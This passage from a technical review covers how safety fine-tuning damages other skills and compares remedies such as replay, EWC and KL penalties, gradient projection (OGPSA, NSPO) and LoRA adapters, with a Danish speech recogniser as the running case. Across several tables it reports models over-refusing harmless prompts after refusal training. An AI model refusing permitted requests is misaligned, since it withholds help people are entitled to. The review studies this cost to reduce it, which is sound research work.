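Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, isolated the effect of the harmless examples more cleanly. They gave Llama-3-8B thousands of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safety training) and sampled 64 answers to each. They kept the prompts that sometimes drew a harmful answer and trained the model on the hardest half, paired with its own safe answers. In a second run, they alternated the same examples with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers.

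| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and harmless, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

The harmless half of the mixture removed more than half of the added refusals of plain harmless prompts, but it raised attack success by 3 points. The model still refused these prompts three times as often as before. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with higher refusal rates. All six of Gupta and colleagues' test sets measure harmful answers or refusals, so the experiment does not show whether the mixture protected mathematics or any other skill.

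The best share of ordinary data in safety tuning may be close to half. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share from 10% to 60% when safety-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. Over-refusal did not change steadily as the share rose, and they place the turning point at 40% to 50%. The model is small, but it is a useful comparison for Danish because the study also covers a language other than English.

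For images, too, more ordinary data means fewer refusals and more successful attacks. When LLaVA-v1.5-7B trained on about 10,000 image safety examples with no ordinary data, attack success was 10.4% and the model refused 1.0% of harmless requests. Adding 10,000 ordinary examples, about half the total, raised attack success to 15.4% and lowered refusals to 0.3%. With 15,000 ordinary examples, the figures were 19.2% and 0.1%. Because the model rarely refused harmless requests to begin with, the equal mixture reduced those refusals by less than 1 point while raising attack success by 5 points.

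Six vision models of 7 to 32 billion parameters lost little skill on average when about half of their training data was ordinary data. Their average scores across four vision tests changed by between +0.3 and −1.2 points. Scores on individual tests changed more, and Gemma3-27B fell from 52.6 to 47.7 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. There are no matching skill scores for training without the ordinary data, so the mixture may not be what preserved the skill. The models were also trained through a LoRA at low learning rates, which could have limited the damage by itself.

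### Variety against narrow habits

Li, Zhang and colleagues studied an ordinary vision skill in *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, but their result helps explain why mixed data works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to choose the name of the object in a photograph from four options. The model's accuracy on different questions about the same kinds of photograph, such as where an animal lives, fell from 53.4% to 43.0%.

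To find out why, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object. This lowered accuracy by about 11 points before fine-tuning, and from 43.0% to 5.6% after it. The fine-tuned model was choosing the object's name regardless of the question, so most of the loss came from a habit rather than missing knowledge. The stock refusals that spread after DirectRefusal training may be a similar habit.

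Mixing in other data broke the habit, and the variety of that data mattered more than the amount. When half of the mixture came from another source, flower photographs with the same naming task hardly helped, questions about text in images helped more, and LLaVA's broad collection of instructions helped most. The new images did not have to resemble the old ones.

Accuracy kept rising until general data made up half of the mixture, although Li and colleagues describe the remedy as a small amount of such data. With that half-and-half mixture, the model had lost only about 1 point on the naming task.

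If this carries over to speech, a buffer that contains only transcription requests will mainly preserve transcription. The developers would also need to include questions about clips, requests for summaries and ordinary typed instructions.

Replay may be less necessary when the learning rate is low. On general vision tests, Li and colleagues' model lost 33.6 points at a high learning rate and 1.5 points at a rate ten times lower, with almost the same accuracy on the new task. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five specialised subjects in sequence, at low rates. Replay raised the final average from 65.1% to 67.0% when they used a LoRA for each subject, and made almost no difference when they trained all the weights. Huang and colleagues' damaging refusal training also used a relatively high learning rate, so a lower rate is an easy thing to try before building a replay buffer.

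### Can a model write its own rehearsal data?

Developers often lack the original training data, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that another model's data can be a poor substitute. Generative replay avoids the mismatch with another model's data by having the model generate a substitute for the old data itself.

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) applied it to safety. The model writes requests on chosen safety topics and answers them. Filters remove requests that are repetitive, off-topic, trivial or garbled. A guard model then checks the answers, and the pipeline rewrites the unsafe ones instead of discarding them. The finished examples make up 10% of the training data when the model later learns a skill.

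Adding safety data to fine-tuning reduced the average share of harmful answers across five skills from 6.3% to 0.6% in Llama-3-8B, from 16.4% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.5% to 13.7% in Mistral-7B. Most accuracy scores stayed within about 1 point of those from fine-tuning without the safety data. Mistral was the exception, losing 9 points on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 4 on medical questions.

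OLMo2's developers published its training data, which allowed a comparison between the model's own text and the original safety data. The model gave harmful answers 0.5% of the time after rehearsing on its own text and 0.6% after rehearsing on the original data. Public safety data was less reliable, and rehearsing on BeaverTails raised the rate to 14.0%, from 1.0% with no safety data.

Llama had the largest relative gain, but most of it came from rewriting unsafe answers, which taught the model new refusals, and little came from rehearsing old behaviour. With the model's raw, unfiltered text, harmful answers fell only from 6.3% to 5.9%. The rate was 5.0% when the unsafe answers were dropped and 0.6% when they were rewritten. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which supervised refusals tend to increase.

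Their method works only on text, so it is hard to apply to skills in other media. A mathematics model can write equations and solve them, but a speech recogniser cannot produce speech. There are at least three ways round this.

- **Synthetic speech.** The backbone writes Danish sentences and a text-to-speech system reads them aloud. The transcripts are correct by construction, but clean synthetic voices rehearse little of what makes real speech difficult, such as noise, accents and hesitation.
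- **Unlabelled recordings.** Before safety tuning, the recogniser transcribes Danish radio or podcasts, and its own output becomes the target. This is distillation on fresh clips. It needs no human transcripts, but it preserves the recogniser's mistakes unless someone corrects them or a stronger recogniser filters them out.
- **Optimised vectors.** SEA could produce artificial audio vectors for ordinary phrases as well as harmful ones. Their dependence on what the model has already learned matters less for rehearsing an existing skill than for teaching safety.

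Unlabelled recordings look most promising for Danish because they add real voices to a 4.2-hour dataset. The image version is even easier, since ordinary photographs are plentiful and the earlier model can answer questions about them. GR-SAP's raw-text result is still a reason for caution, because nothing takes the place of the rewriting step unless somebody checks the targets.

### How small can the buffer be?

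The smallest successful replay buffers contain safety examples. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 mathematics examples after replacing 10% of them with harmful material. Without replay, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time. Distilling on safety examples kept the rate to 2.3% with 250 examples, 2.4% with 150, and 3.5% with 50. The mathematics score stayed between 20.4% and 21.8%. With 250 safety examples, the model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, up from 1.3% without replay.

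Fifty examples helped much less in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), which used supervised replay and a larger training set. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. Attack success fell from about 58% with no safety data to 50.7% with 50 random examples, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000.

Better selection helped most with small buffers. With 150 examples, choosing only refusals and spreading them evenly over types of harm lowered attack success from 27.4% to 20.4%. With 1,000 examples, the reduction was less than 1 percentage point. Pham and colleagues report in their abstract that 0.05% additional data reduced harmfulness by 41%, but that reduction matches their result for 100 examples, which is 0.5% additional data.

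A larger safety buffer can increase both over-refusal and harmful answers. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, over-refusal rose with buffer size. *DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on school mathematics. With one safety dataset, it also found that attack success sometimes rose as the share of safety data grew. In Fang and colleagues' tests, increasing that share from 10% to 30% raised Llama's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suspect that the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that there weren't enough rewritten refusals to fill the larger sample. Fewer than 10% of the generated answers were unsafe and needed rewriting, so a larger sample may contain mostly the easy examples that had barely helped.

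None of these studies shows that 50 skill examples would protect a skill. The mixtures that limited over-refusal during safety tuning contained roughly one ordinary example for each safety example, far more than the 1% to 10% used to preserve refusals. The difference is partly because few researchers have tested small sets of replayed skill examples, but speech recognition probably also needs more replay than refusal does.

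The Danish recogniser's developers have enough speech for an equal mixture of old data and safety data. Yang and colleagues' safety sets for audio had 1,400 items, so matching them one for one would take 1,400 clips, or about 1.6 hours of the available speech. The developers could keep some of the remaining clips out of safety training and use them to compare replay buffers of, say, 100, 500 and 1,400 clips, measuring word error rate and refusals of harmless speech separately.

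## Can penalties or gradient projection prevent the damage?

Replay protects a skill by training the model on it again. Penalties and gradient projection instead restrict how safety training can change the model. They usually need fewer old examples than replay, and the simplest penalty needs none. Penalties have mostly given weak protection unless researchers made them strong enough to block new learning. Projection has done better, although the headline figure for one method overstates its advantage.

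### Three penalties

A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the model moves away from its earlier version. In the formulas below, θ stands for the current weights, θ* for the weights just before safety training, and λ or β for the strength of the penalty.

**Plain weight distance** charges every weight the same price for moving:

L_safe(θ) + (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

A penalty on changes to the weights needs a copy of the old weights but no data. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this anchoring. Yang and colleagues used this kind of penalty, and it clearly preserved speech-chat ability in only one of three audio models.

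**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** charges more for the weights that matter to the old skill:

L_safe(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. To estimate it, developers run old examples through the earlier model and average the square of each weight's gradient. In a well-trained model, this approximates the curvature of the skill's loss, which determines how much a given change to the weight damages the skill. Developers need the old data only once, before safety training begins. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) used 100 batches.

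EWC treats each weight separately, so it can miss damage that comes from several weights moving together. Its penalty strength, λ, is also hard to carry over from one model to another. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) set λ to 0.5, while the Muon-AdamW paper tried values from 1,000 to 40,000.

**A KL penalty** restricts the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move:

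L_safe(θ) + β Σ KL(p_old(·|x) ‖ p_new(·|x))

The sum runs over a set of prompts x. The prompts need no correct answers, because a frozen copy of the earlier model supplies the targets. When the prompts are Danish clips, this penalty is almost the same as the distillation described in the previous section. Like distillation, it works against safety training if the prompts include harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues adapted a related penalty that keeps the model's last hidden state close to the earlier model's on the new task's data. It requires no stored examples, but in safety tuning it would work against the training in the same way.

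All three penalties reduce forgetting but also limit new learning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on old facts peaked at about 93% and then fell as a model learned new ones. With the best-balanced EWC setting, the model learned 94.8% of the new facts and ended with 82.6% accuracy on the old ones. Raising the penalty strength, λ, to 100,000 preserved 86.9% of the old facts, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

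KL penalties gave better results in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), particularly when combined with replay. With β at 0.001, the combination matched the learning of ordinary LoRA training and reduced forgetting more than sevenfold. With β at 0.01, it almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning.

### Penalties against choosing the data

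In April 2026, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* compared EWC and a KL penalty with a method that filters the training examples. The experiment measured how well models kept their safety while learning new skills, the reverse of keeping skills during safety tuning. Three chat models were each trained on general instructions, then school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

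| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Fifth with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

EWC halved attack success in Qwen2.5 but lowered it only from 44.2% to 40.2% in Llama, where results varied by far more than that between stages. The paper describes this small improvement in Llama as a worsening. On a second test, HarmBench, attacks on Llama did succeed more often with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). The KL penalty made little difference to safety in any model. It may have been too weak, since the models learned their new tasks about as well or better with it.

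The filtering method measures the size of each example's gradient and keeps the 20% of examples closest to the median. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those in the middle. Chat models normally write at length, so training them to give one-word answers requires a large change. Limiting the size of each training step helped much less than filtering, and attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 31.2% of the time.

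A result on lost skills is closer to the Danish developers' problem. Training Qwen3 on later tasks lowered its accuracy on earlier ones by 18.5 points without protection, 15.5 with the KL penalty and 4.3 with filtering. The same filter could remove the refusals that least resemble the model's own writing, which would be consistent with Xie and colleagues' results with rewritten safety data. But the refusals with the largest gradients may also be the most important ones for the model to learn.

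### Removing the harmful part of each step

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun et al., February 2026) introduced orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which changes the direction of each safety training update. The method has five steps.

1. Collect a small reference set for each ability to be protected.
2. At regular intervals during safety training, compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set.
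3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, called u₁, u₂ and so on, and drop any that nearly duplicate the others.
4. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract the part that lies along each of these vectors: g̃ = g − Σ⟨g, uⱼ⟩uⱼ.
5. Update the weights with g̃ in place of g.

Suppose a model has two weights, the reference gradient is (1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). By the earlier interference formula, a plain safety step raises the skill loss by 3η, where η is the learning rate. The part of the safety gradient along (1, 0) is (−3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 4), whose inner product with (1, 0) is zero, so the projected step doesn't change the skill loss to first order.

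Projection slows safety training. The plain step lowers the safety loss by (9 + 16)η = 25η, while the projected step lowers it by 16η, which is the fastest possible descent that leaves the skill loss unchanged. If the safety gradient were (−4.9, 1), the projected step would lower the safety loss by only about 1η, compared with about 25η for the plain step.

OGPSA removes the part of the safety gradient that overlaps with the skill gradient, even when that part would help the skill. With a safety gradient of (3, 4), a plain step would lower the skill loss, but OGPSA still reduces the gradient to (0, 4). An older method, gradient episodic memory, changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the skill gradient.

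Gradient projection gives approximate protection because it ignores curvature. It also assumes that the weights move exactly along the projected gradient, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, which can turn the update back towards the protected direction.

### What OGPSA achieved

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised training, DPO, or both in sequence. OGPSA's reference sets held 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. They compared OGPSA with mixing in 10,000 general examples, averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models, and training a LoRA. The table shows every score for supervised training on Qwen, and higher is better.

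| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | Plain tuning | Merged | LoRA | Mixed data | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 65.5 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| WildChat, toxic prompts refused | 16.0 | 64.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 26.6 | 57.6 |
| Stereotype prompts refused | 96.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| StrongReject, with jailbreaks | 44.8 | 90.5 | 66.7 | 95.5 | 70.4 | 87.4 |
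| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| GPQA, science | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 34.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| HHH, helpfulness | 88.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| AdvGLUE, altered text | 77.6 | 69.5 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 75.4 | 69.7 |
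| Reported average gain | | 33.9 | 21.9 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 39.1 |

The last row is the paper's main measure. It averages the percentage change from the original model across the ten benchmarks, so benchmarks with low starting scores count for far too much. Plain tuning lowered SimpleQA from 3.33% to 0.79%, which counts as a 76% loss, while OGPSA's 3.61% counts as an 8% gain. That difference of less than 3 percentage points shifts the gap between the two averages by 8.5 in OGPSA's favor, more than its entire lead of 5.2 (39.06 against 33.91). On the other nine benchmarks, plain tuning has the higher average, 46.2 against 42.5.

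WildChat also distorts the average. Its rise from 16.0% to 64.2% under plain tuning counts as a 301% gain and contributes 30 of the 33.9 points. SimpleQA alone accounts for OGPSA's lead in three of the six combinations of model and training method.

Averaging the raw scores is fairer. The next table gives separate averages for the four safety tests and the six other tests, with the safety average first in each pair. Before safety training, Llama averaged 62.7 on the safety tests and 49.3 on the others, while Qwen averaged 55.8 on the safety tests and 56.9 on the others.

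| Safety / other abilities | Plain tuning | Merged | LoRA | Mixed data | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | 79.8 / 47.0 | 69.9 / 48.7 | 77.7 / 45.6 | 65.2 / 46.5 | 80.1 / 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 / 40.4 | 70.2 / 48.5 | 71.5 / 46.6 | 56.5 / 50.0 | 73.8 / 49.2 |
| Llama, both | 79.7 / 43.1 | 72.7 / 48.2 | 80.1 / 32.8 | 69.2 / 48.0 | 80.0 / 47.9 |
| Qwen, supervised | 85.4 / 53.7 | 73.6 / 55.5 | 88.1 / 52.5 | 68.4 / 52.0 | 83.1 / 55.7 |
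| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 / 55.3 | 63.3 / 56.2 | 74.0 / 54.8 | 60.9 / 56.0 | 78.9 / 56.5 |
| Qwen, both | 88.4 / 51.8 | 77.6 / 54.5 | 89.2 / 42.9 | 73.7 / 54.1 | 87.8 / 55.0 |

OGPSA still does well on this measure, preventing 62% to 99% of the average loss of ability. Its safety average was at most 2.3 points below that of plain tuning. Merging preserved about as much ability but lost more safety, and mixed data produced the least safe model every time. The LoRA comparison is less informative because LoRA's learning rate was a hundred times higher.

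OGPSA most clearly helped with instruction following. Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 41.2 after DPO without OGPSA, but only to 63.8 with it. Other abilities did not always recover. Qwen's AdvGLUE score stayed about 8 points below the original in the supervised run, and its MMLU score after both stages of training was lower with OGPSA (70.6) than without it (72.1).

Sun and colleagues report no error bars. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results don't show whether OGPSA prevents refusals of harmless requests. Some of the SimpleQA loss could come from caution, since a model gets no credit for a factual question it declines to answer.

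### How much reference data does it need?

Sun and colleagues found that 100 to 200 examples per ability were enough, and even 50 kept Qwen's SimpleQA score at about its original level. In the supervised runs, the IFEval score was 61.7 with 50 examples, 63.2 with 100 and 63.0 with 200, compared with 57.3 under plain tuning. Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, 1 hour 49 minutes with plain tuning and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data.

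The reference gradients have to be refreshed during training. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.0%, barely above the 0.8% from plain tuning. Refreshing them every 30 steps raised the score to 3.6%. DPO needed a refresh every five steps.

The choice of examples mattered, but one reference set restored an ability it didn't test. In supervised training, helpful answers alone left SimpleQA at 1.2%, while truthful answers alone restored it to 3.7%. A set of 200 school mathematics problems, which test no factual recall, restored it to 3.4% and also improved scores on competition mathematics. The mathematics and truthfulness sets both contain questions with definite answers, so they may have protected a general habit of answering such questions.

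### Protecting the inputs to every layer

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter form of projection. Their method, NSPO, protects what each layer does with its inputs. A typical layer multiplies its input vectors by a weight matrix W. Put the input vectors from the reference examples side by side in a matrix K. If safety training changes W by Δ, the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same whenever

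ΔK = 0, because (W + Δ)K = WK

To find such changes, NSPO computes KKᵀ once before training and selects its eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005. These are input directions along which the reference examples have almost no component. NSPO then multiplies every safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, where Û is the matrix of the selected eigenvectors. This removes any part of the gradient outside these directions.

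For example, suppose all the reference inputs to a layer are multiples of (1, 0). Projection then turns a row (2, 3) of the safety gradient into (0, 3). This update doesn't change the layer's output for an input such as (5, 0), but it does for a harmful request whose input is (1, 4). If Δ has no effect on the reference inputs in any layer, the protection holds however far the weights move. In practice, the eigenvalue cutoff makes the protection approximate.

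Niu and colleagues combined this with reinforcement learning, in which Llama Guard 4 rewarded safe answers. They built the projection from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. The table compares their method, NSPO, with DPO trained on safety preferences. The first two columns are attack success rates.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
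| Llama 3 8B, original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 13.4 | 96.2 |
| After DPO | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 10.7 | 93.6 |
| After NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 13.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 24.1 | 94.4 |
| After DPO | 18.3 | 40.9 | 80.7 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| After NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 24.1 | 94.3 |

NSPO improved safety with almost no loss of mathematics or coding ability. Its largest loss was about 3 points for Llama on AlpacaEval, a test of following ordinary instructions. Reinforcement learning could explain some of the preserved ability, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. But when Niu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning without projection, general ability fell significantly. A KL penalty prevented that loss but made the model much less safe.

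The comparison with KL depends on the penalty's strength, β, which the paper gives as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. Niu and colleagues also recommend mixing several domains in the reference set, but their detailed results give little support for this. The average over seven ability tests was between 59.2 and 59.3 whether they used code, mathematics, general instructions or a mixture. They did not report refusals of harmless requests.

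Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, used the same kind of projection to protect refusals while a LoRA learned school mathematics from data that was 10% harmful. The harmful score of Llama 2 7B Chat was 3.6% with their full method and 52.0% without the projection. The score was 24.8% when they used 120 harmful prompts to define the protected directions, and 4% to 6% when they used more than about 220.

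Their projection is part of the LoRA, so the adapted layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is the frozen weights and P is the projection matrix. Because P removes the protected part of the input before it reaches the LoRA, the protection does not depend on whether Adam's updates follow the projected gradient. The Danish developers could reverse the roles by building P from transcription clips and training B and A on refusals.

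### Projection for a narrow skill

A few hundred examples can represent a narrow ability better than they can represent general ability, which helps gradient projection. For example, a few hundred Danish clips might define the gradient for transcription well. If safety training updates only a LoRA, each reference gradient also takes little memory, so the developers could store separate ones for noisy recordings, regional accents and questions about a clip.

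OGPSA's reference gradients should come from clips that the recogniser has not trained on. The gradient on familiar clips may be close to zero and mostly noise, and step 3 would scale it up to full strength. Recomputing the gradients during safety training would also help, because they become more informative as recognition starts to get worse.

Abilities outside the reference sets may not be protected. Transcription clips might also protect spoken question answering, as mathematics problems protected factual recall, but the developers would have to test this. The safest course is to build a reference set for each ability they care about, including a set of harmless speech that sounds dangerous.

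That last set may be hard to protect. Teaching a model to refuse "How do I kill a neighbour's dog?" while keeping it willing to answer "How do I kill a computer process?" could require opposing changes to many of the same weights. Projection would then remove much of the safety update, as it did with the gradient (−4.9, 1). Null-space projection could have a similar problem with spoken requests, because harmful and harmless speech pass through the same encoder and probably share many input directions.

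The developers can check for this before training by comparing the squared length of the safety gradient before and after projection. In the worked example, 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length remains. If only a few per cent remains, they will have to protect fewer directions or accept much slower safety training.

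## Does confining safety to a LoRA adapter protect the skill?

Gradient projection needs reference examples for every ability worth protecting. A simpler option is to freeze the whole fine-tuned model, including any skill adapter, and train only a new LoRA on refusals. This has often made reasoning and chat models much safer with little loss of their other abilities. There is less evidence on narrow skills, and none of it concerns speech.

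### The case for a separate adapter

Refusal may need only a small change to a model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, cite earlier experiments in which one or a few directions in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused. But when they trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals, most weight matrices changed appreciably along 40 to 100 directions. They suspected that the unnecessary changes were damaging the model's reasoning. A rank-1 LoRA can change each matrix along only one direction.

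The evidence for a single refusal direction is mixed. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments, removing one direction stopped most refusals in one version of Llama but few in another. *CSULoRA* (2026) estimates safety directions by comparing a model's weights before and after alignment, and describes the result as a proxy that may also reflect other things the model learned.

A separate adapter also leaves the original weights intact, so developers can delete it and recover the old model exactly. But the skill can still get worse while the adapter is running, and switching it off to restore good transcripts also brings back the unsafe answers. The Danish developers therefore need to measure word error rate with the safety adapter switched on.

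### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the 7, 8 and 14 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on DirectRefusal, the set of stock refusals that had badly damaged reasoning in Huang and colleagues' experiment. For each model, they updated all the weights of one copy for five epochs and trained a rank-1 LoRA on another for ten, testing both after every epoch.

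In all three models, LoRA made the answers about as safe as full training did and kept reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model lost a little programming ability and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while some of the 7B model's scores rose. The safety tests used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, and the experiment didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous. The good reasoning scores show that the models don't refuse everything, but they might still refuse harmless requests such as a question about a crime novel.

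A correction to the programming tests helps explain the odd HumanEval scores in Jiang and colleagues' study. The standard test software started every answer for the model with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it made reasoning models skip their reasoning. The sentence also pushed fully tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. So at least some of the damage from full refusal training is refusal to do ordinary programming, which may be easier to reverse than lost knowledge.

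They then varied the adapter on the 14B model:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Modules.** Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. Adapting the feed-forward part alone worked about as well as adapting both. Within it, the "up" matrix, which expands each token's vector, was sufficient by itself. Adapting only the "down" matrix, which shrinks the vector again, was noticeably worse.
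- **Layers.** Adapting layers 17 to 32 of 48 matched adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA and fell slightly behind on programming. Earlier or later groups of 16 layers did worse.

These settings are a sensible starting point, though they come from one model and one dataset. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to improve on them, with little success, by removing the parts of a finished LoRA that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. Safety fell, so they scaled up what remained. The modified LoRA did better than the ordinary one on the mathematics and science tests but slightly worse on one of the two programming tests.

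### How excess rank does damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a simplified model in which a single matrix turns inputs into outputs. They start with a matrix that is perfect at a base task, then train it on a second task. The base task stands for the ability they want to preserve, and the second task stands for safety. Let C be the base-task loss of a model that always outputs zero, so a loss of C means the ability is gone.

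Two quantities determine the damage. The excess rank, Δ, is the LoRA's rank minus the rank that safety needs. The intrinsic dimension, d, measures how evenly the base task spreads over different directions. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of those directions (the singular values of the base task's matrix), with the largest first, then

d = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Their theorem says that, apart from a negligible term,

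loss on the base task ≤ C × Δ/d

In this model, spare rank harms the base task because the safety inputs contain a little random noise along the directions that the base task uses. The correct safety answers ignore that noise, so any response to it counts as an error. Once the LoRA has learned the safety task, further training uses the spare rank to cancel the largest of these responses, so each unit of spare rank deletes the strongest remaining direction of the base task.

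Suppose the base task has four directions with squared strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1. Its intrinsic dimension is 12/9, or about 1.3, and one unit of excess rank deletes the strongest direction, which accounts for three quarters of the ability. If the squared strengths were 3, 3, 3 and 3, the intrinsic dimension would be 4 and the same excess would delete only a quarter of the ability.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations with intrinsic dimensions of 1.2, 15.5 and 118.5. The table applies their bound to each dimension for excess ranks of 1 and 7. A developer who chooses rank 8 when safety needs rank 1 has an excess of 7.

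| Intrinsic dimension | Excess rank 1 | Excess rank 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83C | 5.83C |
| 15.5 | 0.06C | 0.45C |
| 118.5 | 0.01C | 0.06C |

The 5.83C figure is uninformative because deleting directions can't cause a loss of more than about C. The true loss in that cell is between 0.83C and C, since the strongest direction alone accounts for 0.83C. In the simulations, no rank worked for both tasks when the dimension was 1.2. A narrow range of ranks worked when it was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

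The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The model is linear, and training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data.
- The base task and the safety task use orthogonal (perpendicular) sets of input directions.
- Each task's noise is tiny compared with the other task's signal, but not zero.
- The safety signal is strong enough that training learns all of it before using any rank to delete the base task.
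- The LoRA has at least the rank that safety needs. With too little, it can't learn safety properly. If safety had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 LoRA would leave at least 90% of the safety loss.

The same formula predicts that full training destroys the base task completely, but Huang and colleagues' fully trained model kept about half of its average reasoning accuracy. The formula is therefore better for identifying which abilities are vulnerable than for predicting how many points they will lose.

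### Why a narrow skill may get less protection

Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that LoRA spares reasoning because reasoning is complex and therefore probably has a high intrinsic dimension, but they did not measure that dimension. If they are right, a narrow skill may have a low intrinsic dimension and get the least protection. This is an inference from their theorem, and no experiment has tested it on a speech or image component.

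The Danish recogniser's speech LoRA has rank 8, so its change to any one matrix has an intrinsic dimension of at most 8. If that change were the whole base task, a safety adapter with an excess rank of 7 would delete at least seven eighths of it in the linear model. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because the real recogniser also relies on its projector and backbone. Spoken harmful requests also use the same sounds as ordinary speech, so the two tasks are not orthogonal. That overlap might increase the damage, or it might reduce it, because the model has to interpret a request before it can refuse it.

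Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran one test outside reasoning, and its result fits the theory. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on refusals and measured its language understanding with three short-answer tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a lower dimension. But the model was also much smaller than the other three, so either the type of task or the model's size could explain the worse trade-off.

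LoRA also did badly as a baseline in the OGPSA experiments. After supervised training followed by DPO, Llama's instruction-following score was 43.3 with full training and 16.8 with LoRA, and Qwen's was 51.9 and 29.4. But after DPO alone, Llama scored higher with LoRA, at 59.0 against 41.2. Sun and colleagues don't state the LoRA's rank, so these results can't test the theorem.

Learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both methods. Sun and colleagues used twice that rate for LoRA and one-fiftieth of it for full training. Full training did serious damage in the first study and much less in the second. LoRA's advantage may therefore depend largely on the learning rate chosen for full training. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each method and compare models that are equally safe.

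### Safety in an orthogonal subspace

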